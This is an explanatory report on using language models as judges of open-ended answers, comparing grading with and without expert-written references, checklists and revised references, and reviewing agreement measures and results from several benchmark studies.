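# Grading open-ended AI answers against references written by experts

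## What a judge model does and what an expert reference adds

Language models produce far more answers than qualified people have time to read, so developers often have a second language model do the grading, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". They prompt the grading model (the *judge*) to score an answer (the *candidate answer*) or to pick the better of two. In *reference-free judging*, the prompt contains only the question and the candidate answer. The prompt can also include a *reference*, which is material an expert prepared for comparison. A reference can be a full answer to the question (a *reference answer*), a list of criteria for the judge to mark as met or not met (a *checklist*, which many papers call a rubric), or the facts and steps that a good answer should contain (*key points*, or "nuggets").

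### One lease question, graded three ways

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with full answers, arranged in 80 two-question conversations. In one conversation, the first question is how IFRS 16, the international accounting standard on leases, treats short-term and low-value assets. The second is how a two-year telephone lease starting on 1 April 2023 affects a business's accounts for the year ending 31 December 2023, if the business pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each of the next two Marches.

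In the expert's answer, telephones count as low-value assets, so the business may charge the payments as an expense, spread over the lease. The payments come to $21,000 over two years, or $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense for that year is $7,875. The business has paid only $3,000 of that, so it must accrue the other $4,875.

Without a reference, the judge gets the question, a candidate answer and an instruction to identify mistakes, give an explanation and finish with "correct" or "incorrect". To catch the mistake in an answer that reports $3,000 as the year's expense, the judge has to recall the standard and do the arithmetic. With a reference, the prompt also contains the expert's answer, a statement that this answer is always correct, and an instruction to begin by comparing the candidate answer with it. The output is still an explanation and a one-word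 verdict, but the task is easier because most of it is now comparison.

An accountant could turn the same answer into a checklist with three criteria: the response treats the telephones as low-value assets, gives an expense of $7,875, and accrues $4,875. Krumdick and colleagues wrote no such checklists, but *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a set of science and business tasks from the chip company NVIDIA, shows how a judge typically works through one. The judge receives the candidate answer and one criterion, returns yes or no, and repeats this for each of the 15 to 60 criteria that an expert wrote for the task. The prompt leaves out even the original question, because the experts wrote each criterion to stand alone.

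Criteria can have weights. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), which collected finance and law checklists at the data company Scale AI, uses weights from −10 to +10. A negative weight marks something a good answer should avoid, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. On the lease question, a negative criterion could penalise an answer that gives the $3,000 payment as the expense. The expert decides in advance what matters and how much, so the judge only has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then turns the yes and no verdicts into a score.

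Some benchmarks use more than one form of reference. *PLawBench* (2026), a set of legal questions, pairs an expert's reference answer with a list of items to score. Each critical fact earns five points, and each step of reasoning earns ten, but only if the steps come in the prescribed order.

### Settled questions and open ones

A program can compare the final number in a maths solution with a stored value, or run submitted code against tests, but it has no similar way to check two paragraphs on lease accounting. In this report, a task is *non-verifiable* when no program can reliably mark its answers right or wrong. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in roughly the same way, for areas where rule-based checkers are infeasible.

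Other researchers define "non-verifiable" more narrowly. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) keeps the term for tasks with subjective criteria, such as aesthetics or creativity. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also ties it to subjectivity, and divides verifiable tasks into those that a simple rule can grade and those where the grader must reason about whether two answers are equivalent. Under either definition, the lease question is verifiable but hard to verify. The wider definition covers the cases where people actually use a judge model, but it groups subjective questions with hard-to-verify ones, and a reference can have quite different effects on the two.

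The lease question has a settled answer that the candidate must explain in prose. Krumdick and colleagues chose their questions for this property and contrast them with a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, which many different texts would satisfy. Wang and colleagues give another example of an open request, which asks where to have dinner on a Tuesday in New York City with a vegan friend. Many restaurants would do, as long as they are in the city, open on Tuesday nights and serve vegan food.

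Suppose an expert writes a reference answer to the dinner question and recommends one restaurant. If the judge treats that as the only acceptable answer, it will mark down every other good suggestion. Marking down an answer that experts would accept is called *false rejection*. With a checklist of the three conditions, the judge would accept all the good suggestions. But a checklist can cause the same problem if the expert turns a personal choice into a criterion ("recommends this restaurant"). So the form of the reference matters less than whether it gives the only acceptable answer or one of many, and whether the judge can tell which.

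The boundary between the two kinds is blurry. The expert wrote that IFRS 16 "permits" the simplified treatment of telephones, which suggests that an accountant who chose the ordinary treatment might also have a defensible answer.

Much of the published evidence on references comes from questions with settled answers. The finance questions are of this kind, as is most of the work on mathematics, and *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) tested judges on three sets of factual questions. This choice is understandable, since a judge's errors are hard to identify when nobody knows the right verdict. But better grading of lease accounting answers is weak evidence about how a reference would affect the grading of an essay or a treatment plan.

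### Pointwise and pairwise grading

In *pointwise* grading, the judge gives a single candidate answer a score or a verdict. In *pairwise* grading, it compares two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. Either method can use a reference.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between pairwise and pointwise grading. In pairwise grading, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so six models make 15 pairs per question and twenty make 190. Pointwise grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift when the judge changes. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order in which the answers appear. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders, its verdicts were consistent only 65% of the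 time. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

The difference between the two modes matters for false rejection, because a pairwise judge must always prefer one answer, and its choice does not show whether it would have accepted both or neither. Agreement figures from the two modes are also hard to compare. Krumdick and colleagues found higher agreement with experts in pairwise grading, but they built every pair from one correct and one incorrect answer, which makes the choice fairly easy.

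### Measuring fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely the judge's verdicts match those of experts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which both give the same verdict. Shi and colleagues report a measure of this type as "accuracy", the proportion of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer as human annotators.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge badly. Take 100 candidate answers, of which experts accept 70, and a judge that accepts all 100 without discrimination. The two agree on 70 answers, so raw agreement is 70%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

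κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two graders kept their overall acceptance rates but gave their verdicts independently. In the example, p_o is 0.70. By chance, both would accept with probability 0.70 × 1.00 and both would reject with probability 0.30 × 0, so p_e is also 0.70. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0, which means the judge's verdicts provide no information.

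A second judge also accepts 70 answers, including 60 of the 70 that the experts accept. It agrees with the experts on those 60 acceptances and on 20 rejections, so p_o is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.58, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. Raw agreement is only ten points higher for this moderately good judge than for the useless one.

Kappa does not show which way a judge errs. The first judge accepts all 30 bad answers but rejects no good ones, while the second wrongly rejects 10 of the 70 good answers. Anyone worried about false rejection needs that rate separately. Papers on checklists often also report *macro-F1*, which scores positive and negative verdicts separately and averages the two scores. The first judge, which accepts everything, gets a macro-F1 of 0.41 out of 1.

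Marks on a scale need other measures. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the judge's mark and the expert's. *Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's, measures whether the judge puts the answers in the same order of quality as the expert, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, show why one measure cannot replace the other. In their example, five essays have human marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and an imaginary marker gives the same five marks in reverse order. The marker's average and spread match those of the human marks exactly, but the ranking is reversed.

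| Marker | Marks given | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the order | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 4.8 | −1 |
| Gives everyone the average | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 2.4 | undefined |
| Takes five marks off everyone | 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 5.0 | 1 |

The marker with the smallest error doesn't distinguish between the essays. The harsh marker has the largest error but ranks them perfectly, so it is the best of the three for choosing the better of two models, though it would be very bad for deciding who passes an exam. Yeadon and colleagues also use a *weighted kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

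All these measures take the experts' verdicts as the standard, but experts disagree among themselves. If two equally competent accountants differ on one answer in five, a judge that reproduces the first accountant's verdicts perfectly will match the second on only 80% of answers. The 80% figure alone is not enough to tell whether the remaining disagreements are errors or legitimate differences of opinion. In the finance and law tasks of Akyürek and colleagues, kappa between two experts was 0.589. As judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.605 with the same experts and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.535. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, but this does not show that it grades better than they do.

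A judge model can agree with human graders more often than they agree with one another without having better judgment. If its verdicts are close to the majority view, it will agree with each grader more often than two graders, who each depart from that view in their own ways, agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human graders on 85% of untied votes, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%, and they interpreted the result in much the same way. Researchers can also raise the ceiling on agreement by dropping contested cases. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of cases on which their three annotators reached no clear verdict, so their figures apply only to the clearer cases.

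Krumdick and colleagues gave their annotators the reference answer and told them to grade as if it were correct. Badshah and Sajjad also gave their human graders the reference. High agreement in such a study means that the judge model and the humans apply the reference in the same way. It would not reveal a mistake in the reference, or a good answer that the reference doesn't cover.

### From word overlap to MT-Bench

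Comparing a machine's output with a human text is older than judge models. BLEU, made for machine translation in 2002, and ROUGE, made for summaries in 2004, score a text by the words and short phrases it shares with one that a person wrote. Badshah and Sajjad object that such scores measure surface similarity, so they undervalue correct paraphrases and work poorly when many outputs are acceptable. They can also rate a wrong answer too highly. An answer to the lease question that gave $8,775 instead of $7,875 would share nearly every word with the expert's. Krumdick and colleagues compared judges with older methods, including BLEU and ROUGE. Their weakest judge, when given an expert's reference, beat the best of those methods. Without a reference, some judges did no better than word overlap.

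In 2023, Zheng and colleagues added reference answers to the judge's prompt for the mathematics questions in MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. They had noticed that GPT-4 could solve an elementary problem by itself and still endorse a wrong solution after reading it. On ten maths questions, with two weaker models' answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 gradings. When prompted to solve the problem before grading, it failed in 6 of 20. When it solved the problem in a separate step, without seeing the candidates' answers, and then received its own solution as the reference, it failed in 3. The model was an early one and the sample tiny, so these numbers don't show how often a current judge gets mathematics wrong. GPT-4 graded better after solving the problem without seeing the candidates' mistakes, but no expert wrote these references, and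 a reference made this way can be no better than the judge's own mathematics. Krumdick and colleagues later found errors in a good number of the references supplied with MT-Bench.

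## How the judge is told to use a full reference answer

A developer can simply include the reference answer in the judge's prompt, or tell the judge to base its verdict on agreement with that answer. Shi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared several such prompts on the same questions. In their results, the wording of the prompt mattered more than who had written the reference.

Their main prompts are all pairwise, and the judge replies with nothing but the label of the better output.

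### From an extra text to a standard of comparison

LLMBar, a test set for judges, has the simplest design. The general rules in its prompt tell the judge to put faithful execution of the request first, mark down outputs that do more or less than requested, and ignore the order of the outputs. None of the rules mention the reference, which appears after the two outputs under a line describing it as the work of a strong AI assistant. In the *Self-Ref* version, the judge answers the request itself and then receives its own answer as the reference, much as GPT-4 did in the maths test by Zheng and colleagues. *LLMBar-Ref* uses the same wording, but another model supplies the answer.

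The *HREF-Ref* prompt, from a benchmark of human-written responses, gives the judge five questions to consider. Three include a comparison with the reference on following the request (especially its word count and format), natural language, and factual accuracy. The other two concern helpfulness and the judge's own aesthetic preference. Shi and colleagues group this prompt with those that offer little guidance. That is a bit harsh, since the prompt specifies what to compare, though it never presents the reference as the standard a good output should meet.

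The *RefEval* prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct. The judge should check each output's facts against the reference, work out why the reference succeeds and how closely each output matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. The judge still has to decide which output follows the request better.

In *RefMatch*, the final question is instead which output is more similar to the reference. The judge must first identify which aspects of the reference are essential for the request, and matching wording or format doesn't count if the output fails to do what the user asked.

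On the lease question, RefEval and RefMatch should usually lead to the same verdict, because an answer that follows the request correctly also resembles the expert's. On the dinner question, the verdicts may differ, because a RefMatch judge could easily favour the expert's restaurant over an equally good one. RefEval has a milder form of this problem, since a judge applying its rule against extra content could penalise an answer for adding a second suitable restaurant.

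### What the wording was worth

Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 1,385 pairs from five datasets in which people had marked the better output:

- LLMBar-Natural has 100 pairs with an objective difference in quality.
- LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs. The worse output departs from the request but has some superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone or better formatting.
- MT-Bench contributes 200 pairs from two-part conversations.
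- InstruSum has 411 pairs of summaries written to specific instructions.
- HREF contributes 355 pairs on classification, closed questions, extraction, text generation and rewriting.

The judges were 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each judged every pair twice, with the order of the outputs swapped, and the accuracy figures are averages over the two passes. Most of the datasets have no human-written references, so GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the 11, wrote the references. The main results are therefore about references from a stronger model, and only a small follow-up experiment involved a human expert.

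| Prompt | Who writes the reference | 11 open judges, average accuracy | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's basic prompt | no reference | 72.3% | 86.9% |
| Ref-Free (by Shi and colleagues) | no reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Self-Ref | the judge | 73.3% | 86.3% |
| LLMBar-Ref | GPT-4o | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| HREF-Ref | GPT-4o | 74.8% | 84.8% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% | 87.6% |

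The paper's headline improvement of 6.8 points is RefEval's gain over LLMBar's basic prompt. Ref-Free, which is RefEval with the mentions of the reference removed, beats the basic prompt by 1.4 points, so the reference and the instructions on using it account for the other 5.4.

Self-Ref and LLMBar-Ref differ only in who writes the reference, which is the judge in Self-Ref and GPT-4o in LLMBar-Ref. Using GPT-4o's answers instead of the judge's own raised average accuracy by 0.7 points. Changing the prompt's wording from LLMBar-Ref's to RefEval's, while keeping GPT-4o's answers, raised it by 5.1 points. Small changes of wording could also undo the benefit. Accuracy fell to 75.2% when Shi and colleagues merged RefEval with LLMBar's list of rules, perhaps because the merged prompt no longer asked the judge to check facts against the reference.

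The gain over Ref-Free also varied by dataset. It was 7.3 points on HREF and 7.1 on LLMBar-Adversarial, but about 3.5 on InstruSum and LLMBar-Natural. On MT-Bench it was 5.8 points, mainly because Ref-Free did badly there. HREF's own prompt reached 76.5% on that dataset without any reference, close to RefEval's 76.7%.

The choice of test pairs probably favours references. Shi and colleagues used only the InstruSum pairs on which the annotators agreed unanimously, and they left out brainstorming and open questions from HREF, partly because these are more subjective. These choices make the human verdicts a more reliable standard, but they also remove many of the requests for which a single reference answer is most likely to mislead the judge.

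### Weak judges gain most

The averages hide large differences between judges. In the table below, the last column compares RefEval with Ref-Free.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Ref-Free | RefEval | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% | +4.9 |
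| Gemma-2-27B | 82.3% | 80.1% | 84.9% | +4.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 79.5% | +2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.5% | 74.5% | 77.4% | +2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% | +5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 65.6% | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 |

The reference raised the scores of the four weakest judges under Ref-Free by 5 to 10 points, while the three strongest gained almost nothing or lost a little. With a reference, Gemma-2-9B nearly matched Llama-3.1-70B, a model almost eight times its size. References are therefore useful to anyone who wants a cheap judge.

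Shi and colleagues write that RefEval significantly improved every judge over the reference-free baselines. But by their own figures, Qwen-2.5-14B did worse with RefEval than with Ref-Free, and their test found no significant difference between the two prompts for Llama-3.1-70B. They also highlight Llama-3-8B's gain of 17.4 points over the basic prompt, but 12.2 of those points came from the better reference-free wording. The per-judge figures average 75.8% for Ref-Free and 80.0% for RefEval, a gap of 4.2 points rather than the 5.4 in the overall averages.

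GPT-4o gained only 0.8 points over Ref-Free when it judged with references it had written itself. Most of that gain came from LLMBar-Adversarial, and on HREF its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.7%. RefMatch, the second-best prompt for the open judges, lowered GPT-4o's score by about two points. One plausible explanation is that resemblance to a good answer is a better guide to quality than a weak judge's own opinion, but worse than GPT-4o's.

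References written by GPT-4o could add little when GPT-4o was also the judge, so Shi and colleagues also tried references that a person had corrected. A co-author who is an expert in language processing edited GPT-4o's references for LLMBar-Adversarial after reading the request but not the two outputs or the human verdict. With these edits, RefEval's accuracy on that dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4% with GPT-4o as the judge and from 86.7% to 88.6% with GPT-4.1. Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B improved by similar amounts.

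This is weak evidence for the value of human references. The expert edited only 23 of the 319 references, all for pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged using its own references, so its score on those pairs could hardly fall. The 1.6-point gain amounts to about five pairs. Elsewhere the paper reports that GPT-4o scored 88.9% on the same dataset with its own unedited references, which is higher than its score with the edits. Correcting a flawed reference probably helps a strong judge, but 23 hand-picked cases aren't enough to estimate how much.

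### Weaker references and single scores

A reference can also come from a model weaker than the judge. Shi and colleagues tried this with two judges on four of the datasets, leaving out HREF.

| Source of the reference | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Qwen-2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| none (Ref-Free) | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |

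The paper concludes that even a 7B model's answers help the judge. That seems right for the small judge, which gained about two points. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 0.2 points from Tulu-2-7B's answers, which could easily be noise. The paper's text gives a much larger gain for Llama because it uses a baseline of 80.3%, which matches Llama's score on LLMBar-Adversarial alone.

For pointwise grading, the judge scored each output from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues counted the higher-scoring output as its choice. Accuracy for the 11 open judges rose from 67.8% with a basic prompt to 73.6% with a pointwise version of RefEval. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 together, it rose from 80.0% to 81.7%. The pattern is the same as in pairwise grading, but the gain again includes some effect of better wording because the baseline is the basic prompt. Since only the order of the two scores counts, false rejection cannot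 be detected here either.

### Newer judges

All 11 open judges date from 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If the pattern above holds, a current model would gain very little from a reference on these datasets. Testing this extrapolation directly would require running recent judges on the same pairs with and without references. Two studies from 2026 address related questions, but neither makes that comparison.

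Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each judge marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with settled answers, as correct or incorrect. The researchers varied the detail of the prompt and the amount of reasoning, which made 60 judge designs in all, and gave the judge the verified answer in every design.

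Average accuracy was 96.5%, and more detailed prompts rarely changed it, but they did change the kind of mistakes judges made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered this share by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models shifted it by up to 56.1 points. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore differ a great deal in how often they reject good answers, even when both are given the correct answer.

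The 96.5% should be treated with some caution, because the judges' own verdicts helped set the standard. Where at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct, and they resolved only the other 47 items by hand. A mistake that nearly all the judges made would therefore count as correct.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) concerns a more subjective question, whether AI agents handle personal information appropriately. Frontier judges disagreed substantially when they graded unaided, but every pair of judges agreed more when they also saw reference responses with crowdworkers' ratings of those responses. Shi and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect: their 11 judges chose the same output in 76.6% of cases without a reference and 81.4% with RefEval. But as with human graders, judges that share a reference may agree even when it is wrong.

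### Fitting the reference to the answer

RefEval and RefMatch both use a reference written before anyone sees the candidate answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *RevisEval* that this leads the judge to reject good answers when a request has many good responses. They instead make a new reference for each candidate answer by improving that answer.

The method has two steps. Let x be the request, a the grading criterion and y the candidate answer. A language model, the reviser R, rewrites the answer into a better one, r\*, and the judge F then scores the original with the rewritten version as its reference:

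r\* = R(y | x, a)

s = F(y | x, a, r\*)

If the dinner answer recommends a good vegan restaurant but gets its opening days wrong, the revised version should keep the restaurant and correct the days, so that the judge sees the specific error instead of a different restaurant. In pairwise grading, the method picks one of the two answers at random for revision and shows the reviser the other as guidance, with a warning that it may be imperfect.

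Zhang and colleagues first compared their method with human-written references on four writing tasks. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking of outputs by GPT-4's scores matched the ranking by human scores. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation based on the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

| Task | No reference | Human reference | RevisEval |
|---|---|---|---|
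| Summarisation | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Translation | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Turning data into text | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
| Story generation | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

A human reference helped most in translation, where the source text fixes the meaning of every good answer. It hurt in story generation, where the correlation fell from 0.257 to 0.088 with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as judge. One would expect this if the judge treats the reference story as the only acceptable one. RevisEval avoided this harm, but on stories it was only slightly better than using no reference (by 0.013 for GPT-4), so most of its benefit there comes from not using the human story.

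On three sets of general requests, which have no human references, GPT-4 averaged 74.9% accuracy without a reference, 76.4% with its own independent answer as the reference, and 78.1% with RevisEval. The fine-tuned Llama judge's accuracy depended more on which model wrote the reference than on whether the reference was an independent answer or a revision. Its accuracy was 65.1% with Llama's independent answer and 65.9% with Llama's revision, compared with 68.8% and 70.4% when GPT-4 wrote them.

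The method's weakness is that the reviser has to notice what is wrong. If a lease answer wrongly reports $3,000 as the year's expense, a model that doesn't know the accounting standard might improve the prose and keep the number. The judge would then find that the answer agrees with the reference. A reference written independently, as in Self-Ref, at least cannot copy the candidate's mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's independent answer did slightly better than its revision on only one set, LLMBar (79.9% against 79.0%), which includes the adversarial pairs. RevisEval may suit open requests better than questions with settled answers, and it adds no expert knowledge in either case.

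### Checking the ends of the scale

A judge that scores long answers against a reference might give nearly all of them a middling mark, or reward any text that looks professional. *GPBam* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple check for this. The benchmark has 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law. A model reads the facts of a case and writes a full legal opinion, which three open models then grade against the course's reference solution. These solutions average 7,080 words.

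The judge's instructions are stricter than RefEval's. The judge divides the reference solution into sections, matches each to the corresponding paragraphs of the opinion, and gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For full marks, the opinion must cover every aspect of the reference in similar depth and reach the same result. An opinion that deals correctly with two of four sub-points should get about 0.5. The judge may credit a departure from the reference only if certain that it is legally correct and relevant, so in practice the reference is close to being the only acceptable answer. The final score is the median of the three judges' scores, multiplied by 100.

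For every case, Al Zubaer and colleagues also submitted three texts whose proper score was obvious:

| Text submitted as the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The case's own reference solution | 100 |
| The reference solution to a different case | 0 |
| The facts of the case, repeated | 0 |

The solution to a different case is the most useful of these controls, because it is expert legal prose with the right structure and many citations. Its score of zero shows that the judges do not reward professional style alone. Other developers could copy this test easily and at little cost.

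It is also an easy test, as Al Zubaer and colleagues point out. With the reference in the prompt, a judge needs no legal knowledge to see that an opinion concerns another case. The controls fix the two ends of the scale but don't show whether a 60 is better than a 50, and the 32 models in the study scored between 4.8 and 76.4. The controls also don't test for false rejection, which would require the judges to grade a sound opinion by a second expert who had reached a different conclusion.

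A comparison with a stronger judge suggests that the problem is in the upper part of the score range. Al Zubaer and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade 21 of the opinions with the same prompt. It ranked them much as the panel of three judges did (a Spearman correlation of 0.85). Its scores for poor opinions were almost the same as the panel's, but for better opinions its scores rose only about half as fast. Judging by its written verdicts, the difference comes from invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions, which the three smaller judges seem to penalise less, even when given the correct solution. No human examiner has graded these opinions, so it is not known which scores are right.

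## How much an expert's answer helps when the judge cannot answer the question

In Shi and colleagues' tests, the strongest judges gained almost nothing from a reference, perhaps because they could already tell which of two answers to an everyday question was better. On a specialist question, a judge may not know the answer, and an expert's answer then helps much more.

### Specialists and a judge without a reference

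Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, measured how often a judge without a reference agrees with specialists. They wrote 25 requests for advice in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in each pair from their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

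GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 64% of comparisons, while dietitians agreed with one another on 75%. For psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. Random choices would agree about half the time, so GPT-4's agreement with the specialists was only about halfway between chance and their agreement with one another. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement by four percentage points in each field, which is only about one question out of 25.

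In their written explanations, dietitians faulted answers that misdescribed nutrients or allergens, and one psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4, the judge, often overlooked such problems. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, while the specialists wanted short, simple text that would not overwhelm a client. Szymanski and colleagues did not test references. An expert's answer in the prompt might have helped GPT-4 notice the factual errors, but it is harder to predict whether it would have changed GPT-4's preference for detail.

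### Questions the judge got right and wrong

Krumdick and colleagues (2025, last revised April 2026) did test them. They used 160 finance questions of their own, each of which took about an hour to write and check, and the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The finance professionals who had written the questions labelled the finance answers. One mistake anywhere, even in an intermediate step, made the whole answer incorrect. After they removed the 14% of cases with no clear verdict, 1,036 answers remained for pointwise grading and 604 pairs for pairwise grading.

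Five of the six models then served as judges. The experts had already labeled each judge's own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could split the results by whether the judge could answer the question itself. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between judge and experts in pairwise grading with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference.

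| Judge | Got it right: none | Got it right: own | Got it right: expert's | Got it wrong: none | Got it wrong: own | Got it wrong: expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
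| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The expert's answer raised GPT-4o's kappa by 0.14 on questions it had answered correctly and by 0.53 on questions it had got wrong. The other judges also gained more on questions they had got wrong, except Yi, which gained 0.43 on those and 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly. Without a reference, Phi 4's agreement with the experts was no better than chance on questions it had got wrong.

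The judge's own answer helped when it was correct. Zheng and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 graded maths better after solving the problem separately. A wrong answer did not help in pairwise grading and may have done harm. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, though the two intervals overlap. In pointwise grading, some judges did slightly better with their own wrong answer than with no answer.

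Two results suggest that judges don't grade worse on questions they get wrong simply because those questions are harder for any grader. Giving judges the expert's answer removes most of the gap between questions they get wrong and questions they get right, so the candidate answers weren't inherently difficult to grade. Krumdick and colleagues also looked only at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, which removes many of the hardest. Without a reference, judges that had got these questions wrong still reached a kappa of just 0.22, compared with 0.56 for judges that had got them right.

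Pointwise grading gave lower figures but the same pattern. On questions the judge got wrong, kappa ranged across the five judges from 0.03 to 0.18 without a reference and from 0.56 to 0.81 with the expert's answer. On questions the judge got right, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 without a reference and from 0.43 to 0.73 with the expert's answer. With the expert's answer, GPT-4o did better on the questions it got wrong (0.81) than on those it got right (0.59), probably because kappa corrects for chance agreement. If most candidates also get a question right, chance agreement is high, and each mistake by the judge lowers kappa more. F1, which makes no such correction, is nearly equal for the two groups, at 0.84 and 0.86.

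A small judge with the expert's answer can also grade better than a larger one without it. In pointwise grading, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 over all questions with the expert's answers, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without them. The advantage was much smaller in pairwise grading (an F1 of 0.85 against 0.82). A reworded prompt gave almost the same pointwise results.

Some of the improvement comes from the study's design, because the human graders used the same reference as the judge. The strict rule about intermediate steps adds to this effect, since a candidate answer that reached the right figure by a different valid method could count as incorrect.

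*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) raises the related concern that a correct answer often just repeats the reference, so the judge is almost certain to accept it. The study measured the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers, on 500 pairs of answers. The judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 when given the relevant knowledge, and 0.919 when given the reference answer instead. Since the knowledge alone produced about three quarters of the improvement seen with the reference, repetition probably explains only a small part of that improvement.

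Krumdick and colleagues also used only questions with settled answers, so their results don't measure how a reference would affect the grading of advice like that in the dietetics study.

### Whether an expert has to write the reference

An expert's answer differs from a model's in style as well as in accuracy. To separate the effects of the two, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and tested all five judges on them with different sets of references. One set contained GPT-4o's own answers, which people had already judged correct. Another contained expert answers that a person had edited to add an error without changing the style. A third set came from unrelated questions.

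| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 ± 0.06 |
| Written by GPT-4o, judged correct by people | 0.61 ± 0.07 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| None | 0.46 ± 0.08 |
| Expert's answer with a deliberate error | 0.21 ± 0.06 |

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that the correctness of a reference matters more than who wrote it, and the figures support this. Introducing an error led to a drop of 0.48, while switching from an expert's text to a model's checked text led to a drop of 0.08, and the intervals for the expert's and model's texts overlap. The smaller drop might even come from the grading procedure, because the human graders saw the expert's text but not GPT-4o's.

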